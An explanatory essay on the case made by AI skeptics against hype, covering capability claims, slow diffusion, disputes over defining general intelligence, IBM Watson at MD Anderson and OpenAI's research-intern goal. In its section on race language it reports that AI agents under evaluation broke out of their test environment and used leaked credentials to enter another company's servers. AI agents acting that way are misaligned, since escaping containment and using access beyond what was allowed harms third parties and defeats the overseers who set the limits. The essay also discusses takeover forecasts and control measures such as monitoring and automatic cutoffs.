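# The skeptics' case against AI hype: slow deployment, overstated capabilities, and the replies

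## What do AI skeptics claim, and whom are they answering?

AI hype consists of claims about artificial intelligence that go beyond the evidence. Some are hopeful, such as that AI will soon cure every disease, and others are fearful, such as that it will cause human extinction within a few years. The skeptics of these claims include linguists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists, and they disagree with one another a good deal. Some think the technology works badly, while others think it works well and will keep improving but expect it to take decades to change the economy.

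Their writings contain at least four separate claims:

1. AI systems can do less, or do it less dependably, than their makers and admirers say.
2. Useful AI systems reach ordinary workplaces slowly.
3. General intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is far off.
4. The effects of general intelligence would be gradual even if it came soon.

A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each. A new mathematical proof by an AI system is evidence about capabilities, and perhaps about the distance to general intelligence, but it doesn't show how long a hospital takes to change its routines. Adoption statistics help with that kind of question but reveal little about what AI systems can do. No one has yet observed the effects of general intelligence, so arguments about them rely on comparisons with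 older technologies and on reasoning about what would slow those effects down.

### Language models, agents, benchmarks and general intelligence

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain that passes numbers through many layers of simple calculating units. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that during training, the network receives text with the last word missing and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the correct word more probable. This repeats over a vast body of text. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion of these adjustable strengths.

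Critics who call a language model "autocomplete" are describing only the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict words. Developers then train it to hold a conversation, follow instructions, write programs and work through hard problems, partly by having people choose the best of several answers.

An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools and run in a loop. Minton writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that a chatbot answers a question, while an agent does a job. An agent can read files, write a program, test it, check what went wrong and try again without asking permission at every step.

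A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure and compare systems. GSM-8K, for example, has over eight thousand primary-school arithmetic word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research mathematics. Companies usually announce a new model with its benchmark scores, and a good part of the skeptics' case is that these scores are poor predictors of performance in real use.

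"General intelligence", or AGI, is the least settled of these terms. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, defines it as AI that meets or surpasses human performance across nearly all tasks. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that even the shorter term "AI" refers to anything definite. People have applied it to separate systems built for protein-structure prediction, chess, face matching and text generation, and Bender argues that the shared name creates an illusion of one flexible machine. Her objection is somewhat weaker now that a single language model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, though it still applies to much of her list. The vagueness of "general intelligence" harms the debate because two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether general intelligence has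 been achieved.

### The view that the skeptics dispute

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the view skeptics oppose, which he calls the superintelligence perspective, into three claims. The first, imminent recursive self-improvement, is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will greatly speed up progress. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The third, imminent transformation, is that superintelligence will remake the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into ten years, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

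Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, traces the idea of such an explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine able to improve its own design would become better at improving it. Supporters of the idea can now cite measurements. Williams reports that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

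Its proponents range from hopeful to fearful. Morris counts essays by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, among the hopeful versions, and places Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the fearful side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon and a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are in better shape. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes similar forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, is a more recent proponent who spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn as people do limits their usefulness, and now expects superintelligence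 by 2030.

Hopeful and fearful versions of AI hype share premises about power and speed, which is why many skeptics treat them as one opponent. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that AI's boosters and its prophets of doom are two sides of one coin. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that some of the industry's strongest critics share the outlook of its chief executives.

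### Who holds which claim

AI skeptics can point to a long history of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. That same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy, arguing that success on simple problems did not assure success on hard ones and that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a sense of context that no list of rules can capture. As Bender recounts, the United States cut its support after the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation, and Britain did so after the 1973 Lighthill report. Both reports found much enthusiasm and meager results. Researchers call such periods of reduced funding "AI winters". But the skeptics of that era made mistakes too. Dreyfus had been scornful of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. Simon's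 failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence against any particular later forecast.

The best-known capability skeptics today are Bender, Hanna and the psychologist Gary Marcus. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that hospitals, schools, governments and police forces are already adopting AI products that are unreliable, ineffective, unjust and dangerous. Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, meaning that they string words together by statistical pattern without understanding what the words mean. She has not softened this judgment in response to newer models. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) still write of "synthetic text extruding machines" and reject the search for responsible uses as an untenable middle ground.

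Morris, who classes this position as "AI Denial", sees a conflict between calling AI ineffective and fearing that it will spread too fast. The two beliefs are compatible, since an employer can replace staff with software that does the job worse, and Bender and Hanna allege something close to that. Morris has the stronger argument on usefulness. Programmers have adopted AI coding tools widely, and some studies have found that doctors working with AI diagnose better than doctors alone. Morris adds that most uses of AI should be compared with how well people do the job now, and people make mistakes.

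Marcus makes a narrower case than Bender and Hanna, who doubt that computation could ever amount to intelligence. Marcus doubts that training ever larger networks on ever more data will produce it, and would combine networks with explicit rules and logical reasoning. In mid-November Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argued that language models remained unreliable and that the industry's finances made no sense, while conceding that high valuations had lasted much longer than expected. The finances are a separate matter, since a capable product can lose money. Nine days later Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant general intelligence had arrived, because a gifted mathematician had guided the work. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale.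 But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, began by attacking exaggerated products and have since moved to a different argument. In a 2019 talk at MIT, Narayanan explained how to recognize AI "snake oil", an old American term for fake medicine. He granted that AI was making real progress at perception, such as identifying what is in a picture, and applied the label only to programs promoted as able to predict people's lives, such as which applicant would do well in a job. He cited a contest in which research teams had thousands of facts about each family and tried to predict how the children would fare. The best entries barely beat a simple formula with four variables. Narayanan and Kapoor expanded the case into a newsletter and then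 a book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024). The book's central distinction is between predictive AI, which forecasts what a person will do so that an institution can decide about bail, hiring or benefits, and generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. They judged that predictive AI often does not work and may never work well, because so much of a life depends on chance and on facts that no one has recorded. They considered generative AI immature and oversold, but a real advance.

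Narayanan and Kapoor then shifted their argument away from capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described AI as a powerful general-purpose technology in the same class as electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dropped the name "AI Snake Oil" from their newsletter and explained that their view would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. This makes them diffusion skeptics, who expect AI's effects on society to come slowly however fast the systems advance. Morris describes their position, "AI Normalcy", as the view that technical progress will also be fairly slow and that there is no urgency. That description fits their current writing badly, because Kapoor and colleagues expect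 capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for dramatic institutional change.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimates that AI will raise productivity only modestly. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) assumes that firms could profitably hand about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks to AI within ten years, and multiplies that share by an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks. The result is a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percent a year. The estimate depends on its assumptions about capability and adoption, and both inputs are based on what early language-model tools could do. Someone who thinks the systems of 2026 can take on five times as many tasks would get an answer five times as large from the same method.

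Williams sympathizes with what he calls responsible AI skepticism, a position he ascribes to Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others. Responsible skeptics acknowledge the abilities that current systems plainly have rather than dismissing them as parrots. They don't claim that progress is about to stop or that human thought depends on something no machine could reproduce. They disagree with proponents of the superintelligence perspective about speed and scale, expecting slower self-improvement, a patchier and less powerful superintelligence, and a more gradual transformation. One reason is that extraordinary predictions seldom come true. Williams admits that neither this nor any other argument he knows of is decisive, and concludes that governments and the public have to plan for the possibility that the skeptics are wrong.

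One group of critics would consider most of this irrelevant. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Ben Green (2026) argues that hype, whether or not its claims are accurate, does harm by concentrating money and power in the AI industry and by pushing AI into one sector after another without democratic control. Evidence on capabilities and adoption therefore cannot settle Green's complaint. Green's goal is organized opposition, whereas Morris wants the public to understand AI better.

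### What AI can do in December 2026

The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered questions one at a time, while today's agents carry out long software jobs on their own. Kai Williams reports that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. According to Narayanan, AI now writes nearly all the code in many companies, but those companies still need people and the benefit to software users remains unclear. AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that a computer can check the proof step by step.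 Agents have done less well at open-ended research. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents produce research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

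## Why do critics object to the moonshot framing of AI?

The moonshot framing of AI presents the field's work as a race to one grand goal, usually general intelligence, whose achievement will change everything. The metaphor comes from the American program that clearly reached its goal when it landed people on the Moon in 1969. Critics say that AI has no comparably clear endpoint. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not settle whether general intelligence had arrived. Critics also object that a single goal draws money and talent away from other work, and that talk of a race gives too much power to the companies taking part in it.

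### A goal with no agreed finish line

Proposed tests for general intelligence have little in common. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines to soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal, the "coffee test", would require a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

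In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better wording would not help. They contrast artificial general intelligence with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb was a good milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect artificial general intelligence to arrive without any such unmistakable event and to have no immediate effect.

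Narayanan and Kapoor find problems with each kind of AGI definition. They think OpenAI's definition is right to focus on the economy, but it describes the state of the world rather than a system in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. Researchers can therefore tell whether a system clearly meets an economic definition only after the technology has spread. Other definitions require a system to understand and learn as a person does, which researchers cannot reliably observe. Most definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

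Crossing any of these thresholds would not by itself change the economy, because firms would still have to build products, train staff and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of general intelligence would have no implications for businesses or governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was too strong even when they wrote it. According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had since 2019 let OpenAI's board declare general intelligence achieved and withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, so a declaration would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that the two companies had privately tied the term to at least $100 billion in profits. In April 2026, however, the companies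 replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032, presumably because a date is easier to specify in a contract. The change supports Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point about the concept of general intelligence.

A vague threshold can still lie on the way to an enormous change. Industrialization transformed Britain, even though nobody can name the day it became an industrial country. The AI Snake Oil essay partly allows for this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might have some sudden effects, and they want early-warning systems for it. But they object that definitions of general intelligence don't measure how close a system is to this, since a system could meet one of them and still be far from able to improve itself.

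Critics can question the idea of a finish line for AI and still worry seriously about the technology. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern neural-network research, doubts that general intelligence will be the next big breakthrough, because AI systems are very strong in some areas and weak in others. He also thinks AI may already have dangerous capabilities and wants scientists to test for them.

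### What a single goal leaves out

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google, object to general intelligence as a "north-star goal", a distant aim that steers the whole field. One concern is that such a vague goal makes it easier to get away with bad science. For example, a researcher may report that a model has "imagination" or a "world model" without ever having stated what result would count against the claim. Another concern is what they call generality debt. Developers who promise a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, who should benefit and how to test it.

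Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that luck and incentives can determine a field's goals. For decades most AI researchers neglected neural networks, while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules. That consensus turned out to be wrong. They see a similar risk today, because the most ambitious projects need computing power that even leading universities cannot afford, so a few companies effectively choose the direction of research. They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals at once and give the people affected by the results a say.

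*How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard policy brief, makes a related case against building autonomous machines that outdo people at one task after another. It treats intelligence as social, growing out of cooperation, and urges funders to support tools that help people work together. Its examples are Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy.

Companies pursuing general intelligence can reply that their strategy worked, since a field divided among many narrow projects might never have produced today's general-purpose models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote before most of the recent results. They argue from examples and don't measure how much valuable research the pursuit of general intelligence has displaced, which would be hard to do. But neural networks survived because some researchers ignored the prevailing goal, so the success of general models doesn't show that the present division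 of money is right.

A milder remedy is to keep the goal and define it better. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed grading AI systems by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work avoids some of their objections and that they cannot rule out a satisfactory definition. They still prefer to drop the goal, partly because people attach so many hopes and fears to "intelligence" and "generality" that careful definitions won't stop them from exaggerating.

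### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

An earlier AI project had the moonshot label almost from the start. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston launched its Moon Shots Program, which aimed to dramatically reduce deaths from eight types of cancer (Texas Tribune, 2013). The hospital also hired IBM to adapt Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. When MD Anderson (2013) announced the project, it connected Watson with a "mission to eradicate cancer". Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) opened with a comparison to the first moon landing.

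The product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, would combine patients' records with the medical literature, suggest treatments and automatically match patients to clinical trials. Doctors elsewhere would get access to MD Anderson's expertise through a computer or phone. In November 2013, MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) told patients that its doctors would use the system "soon", beginning with leukemia, and that the hospital hoped eventually to have it in every clinic.

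MD Anderson spent about $62 million over more than four years, and the technology magazine CIO reports that almost $40 million went to IBM. The hospital extended IBM's contract twelve times. The project began with one group of blood disorders, then added five more types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. IBM had a large commercial stake in the outcome. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes a contract term that would have paid IBM about a third of the value the hospital derived from a fully operational system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month.

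By September 2016 no doctor was using the Watson system to treat patients, and no hospital outside MD Anderson had tried it. IBM ended its support that month. MD Anderson had switched to new software for patient records, and nobody had updated the system to read them. IBM and the hospital agreed that the system was not ready for clinical use.

Lynda Chin, who ran the project, rejected the word "failure". In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she called the system a technical success and the project an experiment whose goals would naturally change. IBM also said that the pilot had succeeded. The university's auditors found that the hospital had paid for a system it was not using, but their audit does not settle whether the project succeeded, because they examined contracts and purchasing and left the quality of the medical advice to a separate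 review.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the moonshot framing, since poor contracting and a change of records software can also make a modest project fail. The economist Shane Greenstein, whom Advisory Board (2021) quotes, blamed the decision to set a still immature technology "the highest bar possible". The account of the university's chancellor, William McRaven, also fits the critics' case. He said that goals had shifted so often, and staff had documented the changes so poorly, that nobody could determine whether the project had met its revised milestones. Watson was a much weaker system than today's language models, so the project's outcome is weak evidence of what they could do in a hospital. The difficulty of connecting software to patient records is more likely to remain.

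### Race language and the word "normal"

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) cites the speech as an example of language that misdirects law and policy. A race needs a finish line and a prize for coming first, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI has either. They argue that hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI systems, so methods spread quickly between countries, and that a lead of a few months matters little if the economic benefits take decades to arrive. In their view, a country gains more by using AI well than by inventing it first. This argument depends on their forecast of slow effects. If a few months' lead in AI research could grow into a large and lasting one, there would be a prize for coming first.

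James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, is more concerned with who benefits from such talk. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that when the people building AI warn that it may destroy humanity, they cast themselves as its indispensable guardians, a role that calls for huge investment, light regulation and decisions by a small group. Meanwhile, he argues, the public hears less about warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned labor and discrimination but placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models. The order shows where officials placed their emphasis, but it is hard to know whether they would have done more for warehouse workers had they worried less about superintelligence.

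Sinha objects to humanlike metaphors as well as racing ones. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past the barriers around their test environment and used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reporters wrote of "rogue" agents and a breakout. Sinha thinks such words suggest a mind with intentions and distract from the engineering. Even described plainly, though, the incident was a serious security failure, and it is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They distinguish an AI system's capability (which tasks it can solve) from its power (what its surroundings allow it to do). They say that people can limit the power of even a very capable system, but this is possible only if the barriers hold.

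Narayanan and Kapoor proposed the term "normal technology" to counter visions of both utopia and doom. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects that term too. Watters argues that calling AI the latest in a long line of ordinary technologies implies that science and industry always move toward "progress" and everyone else has to adjust. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* traces how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in postwar America. If such interests decide which machines exist, then adopting those machines is a political choice, and people can refuse to do so.

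Watters admits that this reading may be ungenerous, and it partly is, since Narayanan and Kapoor insist that people control how much AI is allowed to do. But the AI Snake Oil essay also advises governments to focus on "enabling diffusion", which assumes that wide use is desirable. That advice is little help to a school deciding whether it wants AI in its classrooms at all. Watters's claim that AI still doesn't work as advertised is weaker. It may be true of many products, but as a general verdict it is hard to reconcile with this year's results in mathematics and software.

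### Does self-interest discredit the companies' claims?

Many skeptics see the industry's warnings as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. They had plenty to be suspicious of in September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in the same weekend, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei mostly agreed with Coxon and published an essay in favor of slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support.

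A slowdown could benefit companies that are already ahead, and costly rules could keep out smaller rivals. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI executives may be acting in their own interest, but conclude that the danger may still be real.

A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. A drug company profits if its new medicine works, so regulators demand trials rather than assume the medicine is useless. Self-interest should lower the weight of any claim that rests on a company's word alone, such as a description of a model that nobody outside has used, but it has no bearing on a proof that a computer has checked. Self-interest could also explain equally well why some executives promise abundance, others predict catastrophe and others ask for regulation, so it cannot show which of them is right.

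Some people who fear AI have no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Some skeptics also have a financial interest, since they sell books and newsletters, but that is no reason to dismiss their arguments either.

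### OpenAI's research intern

An ambitious goal is easier to defend if it has a date and a clear description, because outsiders can then see whether the company missed it. OpenAI has set two such goals. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a reprint of an Engadget report, quotes Altman, who in October 2025 called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. These goals are closer than "general intelligence" to the specific targets that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for.

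On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that people can direct through clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers' computing power had grown too. People still set the research priorities, and agents often needed human steering on longer tasks.

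These figures mostly describe how much OpenAI uses its agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and warned that the amount of code its researchers write is a poor guide to research progress. It set no threshold for meeting the intern goal and named no outside evaluator. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) notes that OpenAI evaluated its own work using its own goal, definition and measurements.

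The description also changed. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* gave the goal as an "autonomous" research intern, but in the September definition the system works under human direction. The claim is quite believable under the September definition, since agents already complete long software jobs. It would be much harder to accept under the March wording, because agents that need frequent steering are not autonomous in any ordinary sense.

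The goal for March 2028 has the same ambiguity, and much more depends on it, because an automated AI researcher would be a large step toward recursive self-improvement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects recursive self-improvement has become OpenAI's "new AGI". OpenAI now says the 2028 system will work under human supervision, while the March article described a fully automated system for problems too large for people. A claim of success in 2028 would mean considerably more than the one OpenAI made this September if the company published the tasks and the pass mark well before the date and let an outside group run the test.

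## What do Narayanan and Kapoor say sets the pace of change?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of change depends mainly on how fast people and organizations adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect this adaptation to take decades.

In their essay's central claim, Narayanan and Kapoor describe current AI as a tool rather than a humanlike mind. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that AI will affect society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also argue that people should treat AI as something they can and should control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

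Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is a median view, so they accept that change could come faster or slower. They attach no probabilities to it. They think a probability needs either a record of similar events, such as a car insurer has, or a precise model, such as a poker player has, and that forecasts of AI risk have neither. They also leave out military AI, because much of it is secret and they think it needs a separate analysis.

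### Four stages, each with its own speed limits

The essay divides the path from laboratory to society into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave each stage a form of measurement as well as obstacles that slow it:

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
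| Innovation | Companies build products, such as an AI code editor | Trials that compare professionals' work with and without the product | Unreliability and the "last mile" of product development |
| Adoption | Individuals start using a product | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Diffusion | Organizations and industries adapt | Economic statistics | Reorganization, laws and norms |

Invention matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because the argument doesn't depend on slow technical progress. They do list some things that slow invention, including herding among researchers, as in the field's long neglect of neural networks. A study of over a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas struggle to break through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research now has this problem. It may, but AI has still improved rapidly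 in 2026.

### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", in which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task themselves. With machine learning they could supply examples instead, and with a language model they can often just describe what they want. If there were a top rung where a system could do everything without further work, the innovation stage would disappear.

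Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this has nearly happened in some areas. A language model makes it easy to build a translation program, and AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But a crash can kill someone, so developers had to expand testing cautiously with each round, and the process took over two decades.

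Lower-stakes products face other obstacles. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Companies may not want to share private data, and a lesson from one firm may not apply in the next. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy, and societies limit how many they allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the systems that recommend posts on social media still need around a million lines of ordinary code, however general the underlying model is. This supporting example is weaker now that agents can write much of that code. The rest of the argument is stronger, because agents still can't read knowledge that nobody recorded or shorten the time a patient needs to respond to a drug.

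The essay also rejects the idea that increasingly general AI will suddenly automate most of the economy. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human labor would remain valuable even if AI one day did everything people do now. Their conclusion depends on there being new tasks that people do better than AI, or that customers want people to do. Past automation always left such tasks, but it never involved a machine that could learn most new tasks as quickly as a person.

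### From adoption to diffusion

A company can release an AI product to a billion people overnight, but those people still need time to change their habits and learn where it makes mistakes. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize this as "deployment is not diffusion". Their best example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which spend longer working through a problem. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, less than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 began selecting the right model automatically. This supports the view that products matter as much as models, and it shows that a developer can sometimes remove a delay with one update.

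Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals have reason for caution. Epic, a maker of patient-record software, had to overhaul a flawed tool for predicting sepsis that many hospitals already used. Most high-risk industries also have safety rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. Aviation regulators, for example, held AI to their existing standards.

Diffusion requires whole organizations to change, and often laws and business models too. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around it. Some institutions barely change. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that people focus too much on AI companies and too little on all the other companies that will have to work out how to use AI.

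Regulation can speed diffusion as well as slow it. A law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid across the United States, which helped online commerce grow. When the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor object to placing animals, people and future AI systems on a single scale of intelligence, as discussions of superintelligence often do. They argue that nobody can define intelligence well enough to compare species this way, let alone measure it on one scale. They care more about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools, and Narayanan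 and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They would compare an AI system with people who are using AI, rather than with an unaided person, which is the more common comparison, and they see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess is an obvious counterexample, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few real tasks are like this, because most don't depend on very fast calculation and many involve a large element of chance that no amount of intelligence can remove. Their disagreement with those who expect superintelligence is largely about how many tasks resemble chess. If most did, people using AI would generally do no better than AI alone.

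Narayanan and Kapoor offer two tests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible forecasters. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they never assumed biology fixes human ability, and that advances in AI could improve people's performance as well as AI's. This fits their view of tools, but it makes the forecasting test harder to run, because someone would have to settle in advance which software the human team may use.

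Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone could stop a highly capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make its aims match human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit a system's power with methods from older kinds of engineering, such as giving it access only to what its task requires, monitoring it for unusual behavior, and installing automatic cutoffs that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

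### Human work as supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if people keep control of AI, a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it. They compare this with factory work, where people once made things by hand and now program machines, watch assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. Besides driving, truckers inspect the vehicle, secure the load, make repairs and talk to customers, and these tasks are harder to automate than highway driving.

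Narayanan and Kapoor prefer occasional audits and continuous monitoring to having a person approve every decision. People would step in when something looks wrong. A reviewer with too many decisions either approves them without thinking or slows the process so much that less careful competitors win.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. But these are only a few companies, in an industry where everybody can see a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and competition pushed companies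 to use such algorithms more heavily. Much office work done by AI may be closer to social media than to self-driving cars, because a bad hiring decision or poor advice can go unnoticed for years.

### From a legal research tool to a changed profession

In Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Paul Ohm (2026) illustrates the chain with a legal research tool. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build the tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examine what might happen during this process.

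If a new model is much better at analyzing court cases, a developer still has to turn it into a product that finds the right law and doesn't invent cases. Testing that product is difficult because a good legal brief has no single correct form, and even other lawyers struggle to judge whether a client got good service. Lawyers then have to learn which answers they can trust and fit the tool into their routines. Curl and colleagues say this is why better models had not yet produced more reliable legal products.

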